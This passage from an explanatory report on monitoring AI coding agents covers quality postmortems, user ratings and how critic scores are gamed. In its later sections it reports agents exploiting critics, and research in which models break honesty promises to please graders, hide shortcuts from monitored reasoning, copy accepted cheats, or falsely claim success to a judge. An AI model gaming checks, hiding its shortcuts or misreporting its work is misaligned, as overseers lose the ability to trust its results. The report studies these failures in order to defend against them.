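| 70% to 60% | 350 | 6,900 |
| 70% to 67% | 3,800 | 74,000 |

These figures assume that sessions are independent, which they rarely are. If each developer contributes ten sessions whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, the figures nearly double, although having the same developers in both periods cancels some of that increase. The figures also assume that the mix of tasks and the critic's error rates stay the same.

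Using only pass or fail marks also wastes information. If the critic's scores follow bell curves consistent with its AUROC of 0.69, comparing average scores instead of pass rates would cut the 6,900 sessions needed to about 3,500. That is still ten times as many as the team would need if it knew the real outcomes.

### False alarms and false calm

A large provider can collect 7,000 sessions very quickly, so chance is less of a problem for it than the many other things that can move a pass rate by two points.

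A change in the mix of tasks can cause a false alarm. Suppose the agent succeeds at 80% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. If easy tasks go from two thirds of the tasks to one third, the overall success rate falls from 70% to 60%, although the agent is as good as ever on both kinds.

The opposite shift, toward easier tasks, can hide a real decline. Suppose success falls to 75% on easy tasks and 45% on hard ones, and users react by doing more of the hard tasks themselves. If easy tasks rise to five sixths of the agent's work, the overall rate is still 70%. This is a natural reaction to an agent that has started to fail, so the average can stay steady just when users have lost confidence in the agent.

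A new version of the critic, or a new rubric like DX's, can have the same effect. If an update to the OpenHands critic passed two more sessions in every hundred, regardless of their quality, it would offset the 1.9-point fall.

Finally, a critic can judge a new agent model differently from the old one, as some of the OpenHands critics seem to have done with Sonnet and Opus. If the new agent succeeds only 60% of the time but the critic passes 73% of the agent's failures instead of 68%, the pass rate stays at 81%.

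### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

Users have sometimes noticed a decline before a company's own measures detected it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes a clear case involving its Claude models.

On 5 August, a bug began sending 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The other sometimes dropped the most probable next token from consideration. On 29 August, a routine change to how the servers shared their load made the first bug worse, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

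Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, as the reports became more frequent. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), reports mitigations for all the identified causes on 12 September and lists the incident as closed on 17 September.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial releases had all missed the decline. Anthropic gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its benchmark result can still be correct. The evaluations were also noisy, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load change.

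A session score averaged over all users would probably have missed the early stage too. Suppose the first bug affected 0.8% of sessions and cut their success rate from 70% to 40%. The overall rate would fall only to 69.8%, and detecting that drop would take more than half a million sessions per period, even if the outcome of every session were known. Comparing affected sessions with unaffected ones would take about 40 of each. To make such comparisons, a team needs to record which server, build and settings handled each session.

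The bug was also worse for some users than the average suggests, because once a request went to the wrong server, that user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Those users were right that Claude had become worse, while others saw nothing unusual.

Afterwards, Anthropic developed evaluations that better separate working systems from broken ones, and committed to running quality checks continuously on the systems serving real users. It also added a test for unexpected characters. It still asked users to keep reporting problems.

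### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

A similar episode followed within a year. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes in the product. The underlying model service was unaffected.

| Change | In effect | Result for users | What the checks had shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
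| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning on every turn after an hour's break | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools | No fault |
| Instruction to keep messages short | 16 to 20 April | Worse coding | No fall in weeks of tests |

The tests had detected the loss of quality from the lower reasoning default. Anthropic decided that shorter waits were worth the loss, and users disagreed. No score could have settled the disagreement, because it was about how much quality to give up for speed.

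Deleting the reasoning made the agent get worse within a session, but the cause was a change in the software from one week to the next. Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it on every later turn, so the agent kept working but gradually lost the reasons for its earlier decisions. The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week.

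An ordinary fixed set of tasks would not have revealed this bug, because an automated run doesn't stop for an hour and then resume. Comparing segment scores from before and after long breaks might have revealed it. If scores had fallen in sessions with long breaks but not in uninterrupted ones, that would have pointed to the cause.

The instruction to keep messages short limited text between actions to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines of its instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both models it tested. If that means a fall from 70% to 67%, a smaller test could easily miss it, as the earlier table shows. Such an instruction could also shift a critic's scores simply because it changes the closing message that the critic reads.

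Anthropic responded by having more of its staff use the same version of Claude Code as the public. It now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions. It gives changes that could reduce quality a longer trial period and releases them gradually. Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made the fixes possible.

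### An unresolved case at OpenAI

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex, and reached a less definite answer. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports no single large problem that would explain a steady decline. OpenAI instead attributed the complaints to a combination of smaller faults and shifts in behaviour, some of them encouraged by new features such as compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the agent can continue.

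That review seems to have missed at least one fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the developer johnzfitch, says that a security step run at every Codex startup had caused a regression since the release of 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. The developer reported the cause on 8 January 2026, with measurements and a way to reproduce it, and a fix followed the next day. This is the developer's own account, and the fault may explain only a little of what other users had noticed.

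These cases show that steady dashboard metrics are a poor reason to dismiss a growing number of specific complaints. They don't prove that users are generally better than automated measures at noticing a decline, because companies publish postmortems mostly when complaints turn out to be justified, and unfounded complaints are rarely documented.

### User ratings as a second signal

Complaints are hard to count, so developers can also ask users for ratings. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) asked OpenHands users for a rating of one to five stars after each segment. They collected more than 36,000 sessions from 15,000 users. Users rated only about 5% of these sessions, 1,747 in total, and gave an average of 4.07 stars.

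At that response rate, 7,000 sessions produce about 350 ratings. Judging by the prediction errors that Chen and colleagues report, ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.25 stars. With 350 ratings per period, a team could reliably detect a fall of about a quarter of a star, for example from 4.07 to 3.81.

Low ratings often have specific causes. Chen and colleagues read 20 low-rated sessions and found that repeated errors, such as failed tests and missing dependencies, had made users increasingly frustrated. But ratings were only weakly correlated with whether the agent committed code (0.10) or pushed it to the shared project (0.12).

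Users who rate sessions may differ from those who don't. Rated sessions had noticeably more user messages, although the other differences were small. The mix of users who rate can also change over time. If news spreads that an agent has become worse, annoyed users may start rating more often, and the average rating will then exaggerate the decline in quality.

Chen and colleagues tried to get more out of the few ratings by training a model to predict the missing ones. They combined the two like this:

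estimate = average rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

The term in brackets adjusts for chance differences between rated and unrated sessions, and λ is larger when the predictions are better. Chen and colleagues report that the method narrowed the margins of error by almost 40% on average.

That gain looks too large. The best predictor had a correlation of only 0.29 with real ratings, which by the standard formula should narrow the margins by about 4%. The discrepancy may be because the predictor was trained on some of the same rated sessions, which would make its predictions look better than they are. The correction also requires rated and unrated sessions to come from the same population, and their different message counts raise some doubt about that. General-purpose language models that read the whole session did worse than the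 best predictor, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.23.

The same formula can combine a critic with human checks. Reviewers judge a random sample of sessions, and the critic scores every session. With the OpenHands critic's pass marks, this would reduce the number of sessions reviewers need to judge per period only from 350 to about 335, even with twenty times as many unjudged sessions, so the critic is not a substitute for human reviews.

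User ratings are most useful when other measures don't match users' opinions. GPT-5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, but OpenHands users rated it lower in four of the seven matching kinds of work. Overall, its ratings were 7.8% lower, and its sessions had 32% fewer user messages. Some of the seven comparisons use as few as 35 ratings, so their results are rough. Still, a team that switched models based only on benchmark scores could have made its users less satisfied without noticing.

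A product should ask users for their ratings before it shows the critic's score, so that the score doesn't influence the ratings. It should also ask for an example of what went wrong, since specific examples helped Anthropic find its bugs.

### Combining the checks

Running the same set of tasks in each period keeps changes in users' requests from affecting the comparison. It also takes fewer runs, because differences between tasks cancel out. In Shi and Assunção's data on older models, differences between attempts at the same task make up 42% of the variation in outcomes. At that share, a team could detect the fall from 70% to 60% with about 150 runs per period instead of 350. The runs should use the same build and servers as real users, and include long sessions, resumed sessions and instructions given early on.

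For real sessions, the team should compare results for the same mix of tasks. In the example where easier work hid a decline, it could calculate both periods with the original mix of two thirds easy tasks, which would put the second period at 65% instead of 70%. A gradual release works even better if the product assigns new conversations to the old or new version at random, as Chen and colleagues did, because both versions then get the same mix of tasks in the same weeks.

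The team should keep the critic's model, input limit and pass threshold the same during these comparisons. If it has to replace the critic, it can rescore saved sessions from earlier periods with the new version. An unchanged critic can still misjudge a new agent, so the team also needs to check outcomes on a random sample of sessions. With 50 judged sessions per month, it could reliably detect a month-to-month fall in the success rate only if the fall was about 27 percentage points or more. Detecting smaller falls would require several months of checks or more reviewers.

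Each measure can move without the others, and the combination helps to narrow down the cause:

| Critic's pass rate | Fixed tasks | Random outcome checks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | Steady | The critic changed, or it judges the new agent differently |
| Falls | Steady | Fall | Harder work, or a fault that the fixed tasks don't cover |
| Steady | Fall | Fall | The agent is worse and the critic misses it |
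| Steady | Steady | Fall | Harder work or an uncovered fault, which the critic also misses |
| Steady | Steady | Steady, but ratings fall | Slower responses, a change in style or a different group of raters |

A team that tests for a change every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year when nothing has changed. Unless the possible harm is serious, the team can confirm an alarm with a fresh sample before acting. If a recent update is the likely cause and is easy to undo, the team can restore the previous version first and look for the fault afterwards.

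## How scores are gamed and how to protect them

Gaming can also keep a score high while the work gets worse. Gaming means raising a score without raising the quality it is meant to measure, and it can be unintentional. It can start when software picks the session with the highest score. The pressure on the score grows when an agent revises its work to reach a target score, and grows further when developers train the agent on the score.

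### Picking the highest of many scores

A user who reads sessions one at a time sees a critic's worst mistakes only as often as the critic makes them. Picking the highest-scoring attempt out of many makes those mistakes appear far more often, because a bad attempt with a very high score is chosen over good ones with lower scores.

Suppose 60% of an agent's attempts succeed, and the critic scores each of them at 80%. Another 38% fail and get 40%. The last 2% also fail, but they look so convincing that the critic gives them 99%. This critic has an AUROC of 0.95, far better than the OpenHands critic's 0.69. If software picks the highest-scoring of N independent attempts, it gets a success whenever there is at least one success and no convincing failure:

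P(success) = 0.98^N − 0.38^N

| Attempts | Chosen attempt succeeds | Chosen attempt is a convincing failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 2% |
| 2 | 82% | 4% |
| 4 | 90% | 8% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |
| 32 | 52% | 48% |

The critic helps a lot when choosing among four attempts, but with 32, the user would do better to take the first attempt, and almost half of the chosen sessions are failures shown with a score of 99%.

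Some of the critics that Wang and colleagues trained follow a similar curve. On the 148 benchmark problems with mixed outcomes, the survival critic without the rubric picked a successful attempt 65.3% of the time from two attempts, 68.7% from four and 63.6% from eight. The drop could be due to chance or to a bias toward one of the two models whose runs were in the pool. The released critic's success rate was still rising at eight attempts, the most the team tried.

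*Reasoning critics enable better parallel search for software engineering agents*, a research post by the cloud computing company Nebius, describes the same problem. Searching through more attempts makes it more likely to find ones the critic misjudges. When Nebius used a critic to choose each step of a run from several candidates, the predicted value rose during runs that ended in failure.

One remedy is to repeatedly add the runs that the search favours to the critic's training data and retrain the critic, but Nebius calls this expensive. Nebius also trained critics with a larger penalty for passing a bad run than for rejecting a good one. These critics passed fewer bad runs but sometimes gave every attempt a zero, including the correct one. On 50 problems with ten attempts each, a cautious critic and a lenient one were about equally good at picking a successful run.

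### Revising until the score is 5

An agent that sees its score can work on raising it, as in the OpenHands revision loop. Greptile's *Agent Skills* documents a more ambitious version called greploop, a set of instructions for the coding agent Claude Code. In each round, the agent requests a Greptile review, reads the score and comments, and makes the code changes it decides are needed. Greptile's *Greploop* (2026) describes the goal as "a perfect review". The agent stops when the score is 5 out of 5 with no open comments, or after five rounds.

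There is a good case for this because Greptile's comments refer to specific lines, and fixing a real fault they identify improves the code whatever happens to the score. It also saves a colleague from finding the same fault. When the loop runs out of rounds, it reports its final score and the remaining issues.

But the agent also decides which comments are false positives and marks those as resolved without changing the code. A summary such as "Resolved: 7 comments" doesn't show how many comments led to fixes and how many the agent dismissed. A related skill, check-pr, also handles comments from human reviewers and resolves their threads after the agent makes its fixes.

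The loop can improve the code and still make the score less useful to the next reader. Imagine 100 pull requests, of which 40 get a 5 on the first review and 60 get less. Of the 40, 36 are sound. Of the 60, half are sound. The agent then brings all 60 up to a 5, but it really repairs only 15 of the 30 faulty ones:

| | First review | After the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Sound changes | 66 | 81 |
| Changes with a 5 | 40 | 100 |
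| Faulty changes with a 5 | 4 | 19 |
| Share of 5s that are sound | 90% | 81% |

The code is clearly better, but the score no longer distinguishes one change from another. Before the loop, a colleague who read every change that scored below 5 would have opened 30 of the 34 faulty ones. After the loop, no change scores below 5, so that colleague would open none.

Whether the loop does harm depends on how well people would have checked the changes without it. If the colleague catches 55% of the faults in the changes they read, as in the earlier examples, about 17 faulty changes get through without the loop and 19 with it, but with the loop the colleague has 60 fewer changes to read. Running the loop and then reading the 60 changes that started below a 5 lets the fewest faulty changes through, about 11. The colleague needs to know the first score to do that, so a product should show "5, up from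 3 after four rounds, two comments dismissed" instead of a plain 5.

### Training an agent on the score

Unlike selection and revision, training changes the agent's model, so whatever the model learns about the score carries over to every later session.

Wang and colleagues tried a mild form of this. They used their critic to choose real segments as training examples for an open coding model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, and compared the result with two other sets of examples. Each set had 3,673 segments, and the test was the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified:

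| Training examples | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 233 (46.6%) |
| Random segments | 231 (46.2%) |
| Segments with the highest critic scores | 239 (47.8%) |
| Segments whose code all survived | 252 (50.4%) |

Choosing by the critic's score gained six solved problems, which could easily be chance. Choosing by whether the code actually survived gained 19, though some of those may be luck too. This suggests that a critic's score is a poor substitute for the outcome it predicts.

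In this experiment, the benchmark's tests provided a check independent of the critic. Training on a segment with an undeserved high score teaches the agent to produce more work like it, and if the same critic then scores the new agent, it will probably overrate that work too. The average score would rise whether or not the work had improved, and without an independent check the team might not notice the difference. Wang and colleagues warn that relying on critic scores as the only measure of quality could lead to reward hacking, where a model games its reward.

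Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on scores, because the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents to give them opposite beliefs. In one set of documents, the grader (the automated process that scores the model) rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other set swaps these preferences.

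The copies then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a coding task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. More training had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests with harmless preferences, such as quotation mark style, though its strength varied between tests.

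Højmark and colleagues count a monitor in a working product as a kind of grader. An agent that tends to cater to graders might therefore cater to a session critic if it knew about one. The researchers didn't test this, and the versions they used weren't finished products.

Training can also change what an agent reveals about its work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts extended to the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

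If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a similar run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention them less often. A session critic also reads what the agent writes, so an agent trained to score well with one could learn to leave out the admissions that the critic depends on.

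### Cheating that spreads without training

Agents can also learn to cheat from what they read. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which agents wrote code for tasks with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The agents were instructed not to cheat to pass the test and to report the problem if they couldn't finish.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time in the first experiment. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, which an automated check had marked as accepted or rejected. Once a teammate's cheat appeared there as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The effect partly persisted when the same conversation moved on to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated,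 compared with 32% of those who hadn't.

Correcting the mark afterwards reduced cheating only somewhat. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered cheating from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats still cheated. When an honest teammate gave a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no marks, compared with 82% if the cheat was already marked as accepted.

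Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model. The effect also appeared in the other OpenAI models that Vaid tested. Claude Opus 5.5, however, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So a team can't assume that its own agent will behave like the OpenAI models or like Claude.

Vaid's experiments changed only the text the models could read, while the results from Højmark and colleagues and from Google came from training. None of the three tested a score that users see. Still, if a team's agents can read earlier sessions together with their scores, they have something close to Vaid's shared record, and a high score on a bad session could have the same effect as an acceptance mark.

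### Critics misled by the agent's account

An agent can mislead a critic without knowing that the critic exists. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a study of AI judges for agents that use websites, found that judges readily agree with an agent's reasoning even when that reasoning is wrong. One agent failed several times to apply a filter, then claimed it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim in its own reasoning and marked the run as successful.

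*Gaming the Judge* (2026) measured how much an agent's words can affect its scores, also on web tasks. The researchers changed only the agent's stated reasoning, not its actions or their results. For two of the nine judges, false claims of progress raised the share of failed runs judged successful by 20 to 30 percentage points. A confident tone alone had a smaller effect. Judges that were about equally accurate on the original runs differed widely in how easily the changes misled them, so an ordinary accuracy test can't show whether a critic resists this kind of manipulation.

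Warning the judges not to trust the agent's account reduced the effect but didn't remove it. For GPT-4o, the increase fell from 27 points to 18. Judges that were less affected also tended to recognise fewer real successes. All the judges were older models, and newer ones may be less affected.

A critic can instead ignore the agent's account and read only the result, but then it misses faults in how the agent got there. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in a simulated customer support desk, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply failed to detect four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the matching faultless runs just as often.

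When Mohammadi told the same model to check every step, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 faultless runs. It was much worse at checking the reply. Of four invented promises to customers, it flagged one every time and the other three only once in 42 cases. A critic for coding sessions could likewise check the agent's commands thoroughly but barely check a closing message that describes tests nobody ran.

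### Rankings, easy tasks and vendors

People also respond to scores. If a company ranks developers by their average session score, much of the ranking will be luck. If ten equally capable developers each ran 20 sessions with an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, the best and worst success rates would typically be about 30 percentage points apart, even if every session were scored correctly.

A developer near the bottom can easily move up by running the same request several times and keeping the session with the highest score. The developer could also ask for less. In the online shop, a request to correct the time zone only in the order list would probably earn a high score but leave the invoices wrong. Giving the agent easier tasks would also raise the average, with no change in the agent or the developer's skill.

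Giving an agent the tasks it does well is usually sensible, but it becomes a problem when someone mistakes the resulting higher average for better work. DX advises customers to compare the same team, tool and type of work from one period to the next, and to inspect representative sessions before acting on an average. Some managers may skip these steps because they take longer than reading a league table.

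Vendors have a similar conflict of interest when they grade their own product. OpenHands makes both an agent and the critic that scores it, and Cognition's agent rates its own confidence. A vendor could make its agent look better by lowering the threshold for a pass. Users might welcome the higher scores, since people in the puzzle study by Fregosi and colleagues found confident advice more useful. There is no sign that OpenHands does this, and it published the results of several critics that did worse than random choice. Anyone can also download its critic and rubric and test them.

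Publishing a critic lets anyone who wants a high score test their work against it privately until it passes. For a vendor's own score, publishing the critic is probably still worthwhile, because a buyer can then run it on sessions with known outcomes from its own projects. Those results are better evidence than the vendor's figures.

### Protections and their costs

A team can keep a second critic that the agent never sees and that isn't used to choose attempts. If the first critic's scores rise and the second's don't, someone should find out why. In the selection example, 15 of every 100 sessions chosen from eight attempts are convincing failures. A second critic that flags 70% of failures and 20% of successes would flag about 10 of those 15. It would also wrongly flag 17 of the 85 successes, and someone would have to read those too.

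This works only if the two critics make different mistakes. A second critic trained on the same outcomes and rubric labels could pass most of the same 15. It should have a different base model and different training data, which makes it expensive to build, although running it may cost little. It also becomes less useful as the team uses it to choose agent versions, because picking the version it scores higher also selects for its mistakes.

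Random human audits are harder to game, since neither the agent nor the developer knows which sessions someone will read. The auditor shouldn't see the score, and the sample should include plenty of sessions with top scores, where gamed work ends up. The main drawback is the time audits take. In the greploop example, 19% of the changes that scored 5 are faulty, so 20 audits would almost certainly find at least one faulty change. But distinguishing that 19% from the 10% that readers had learned to expect takes about 100 audits, or 50 hours of work at half an hour each.

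Later outcomes, such as bugs reported after the merge, take less work to collect and reflect what users care about, but they arrive weeks late and many sessions never have any. Bug reports are less likely than merges or code survival to be influenced by the score itself, because a bug shows up in use even if nobody read the code. However, someone has to trace each bug back to the session that caused it.

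Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agent can't read, so that other agents never see a cheat marked as accepted. Someone has to write these tests for each task, which is hard when the task is new. An agent that can submit repeatedly will also gradually learn something about the tests from the results.

Developers can also prevent an agent from seeing how its work is checked. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes agents that change thousands of the company's software components without direct supervision. The agent can call a verification tool, and sometimes must, but it has no information about what the tool checks or how. The tool chooses checks based on the project's contents and returns only the relevant errors, or a very short message if every check passes. If a check fails at the end, the agent can't open a pull request.

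After those checks, an AI judge compares the change with the original request. The judge doesn't receive the agent's account of its work, so a false closing message can't influence it. It vetoes about a quarter of sessions, most often because the agent did something outside the request. The agent corrects its course after half of the vetoes.

Spotify presents the design mainly as a way to give the agent useful feedback without filling its limited input with detail, and protection against gaming is a side benefit. How much it protects is unknown because Spotify had not yet tested the judge against known outcomes. Some of the 250 vetoes may have been wrong, and some of the 125 corrections may have passed the judge without fixing the problem. Hiding the checks also makes it harder for the agent to diagnose faults and for engineers to work out why a sound change didn't pass. A judge that reads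 only the final change will also miss harm that leaves no trace in it, such as a command that deleted test data.

### Should the agent see its score?

Hiding everything from the agent would protect the score best, but it would also deprive the agent of useful feedback, such as the specific notes that helped coding agents in the study by Mei and colleagues. Protecting the score is unlikely to justify that loss by itself.

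The agent doesn't need the score to benefit, though. Those notes pointed to particular faults, which a percentage can't do. Knowing what counts as acceptance can even invite cheating. In one of Vaid's comparisons, 30 of 68 agents cheated when a sentence told them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 did. (The second group also had an empty team record, so the two conditions differed slightly.)

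A reasonable compromise is to send the agent the faults and the evidence for them, but withhold the score, the threshold and the critic's name. The software can still use the score to determine whether another round is needed, without revealing how close the agent came to the threshold. The agent loses very little this way. This doesn't prevent gaming completely, because an agent can still make a comment go away without fixing the underlying fault, and a long loop gives it more chances to do so.

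For that reason, the final score shown to the user should come from a critic that gave the agent no feedback. If a team can run only one critic and people read most changes anyway, using it for feedback is probably the better choice, because it improves the code they read. If people use the score to decide what to read, the team should not use the critic for feedback, or should at least show the score from before the first revision.
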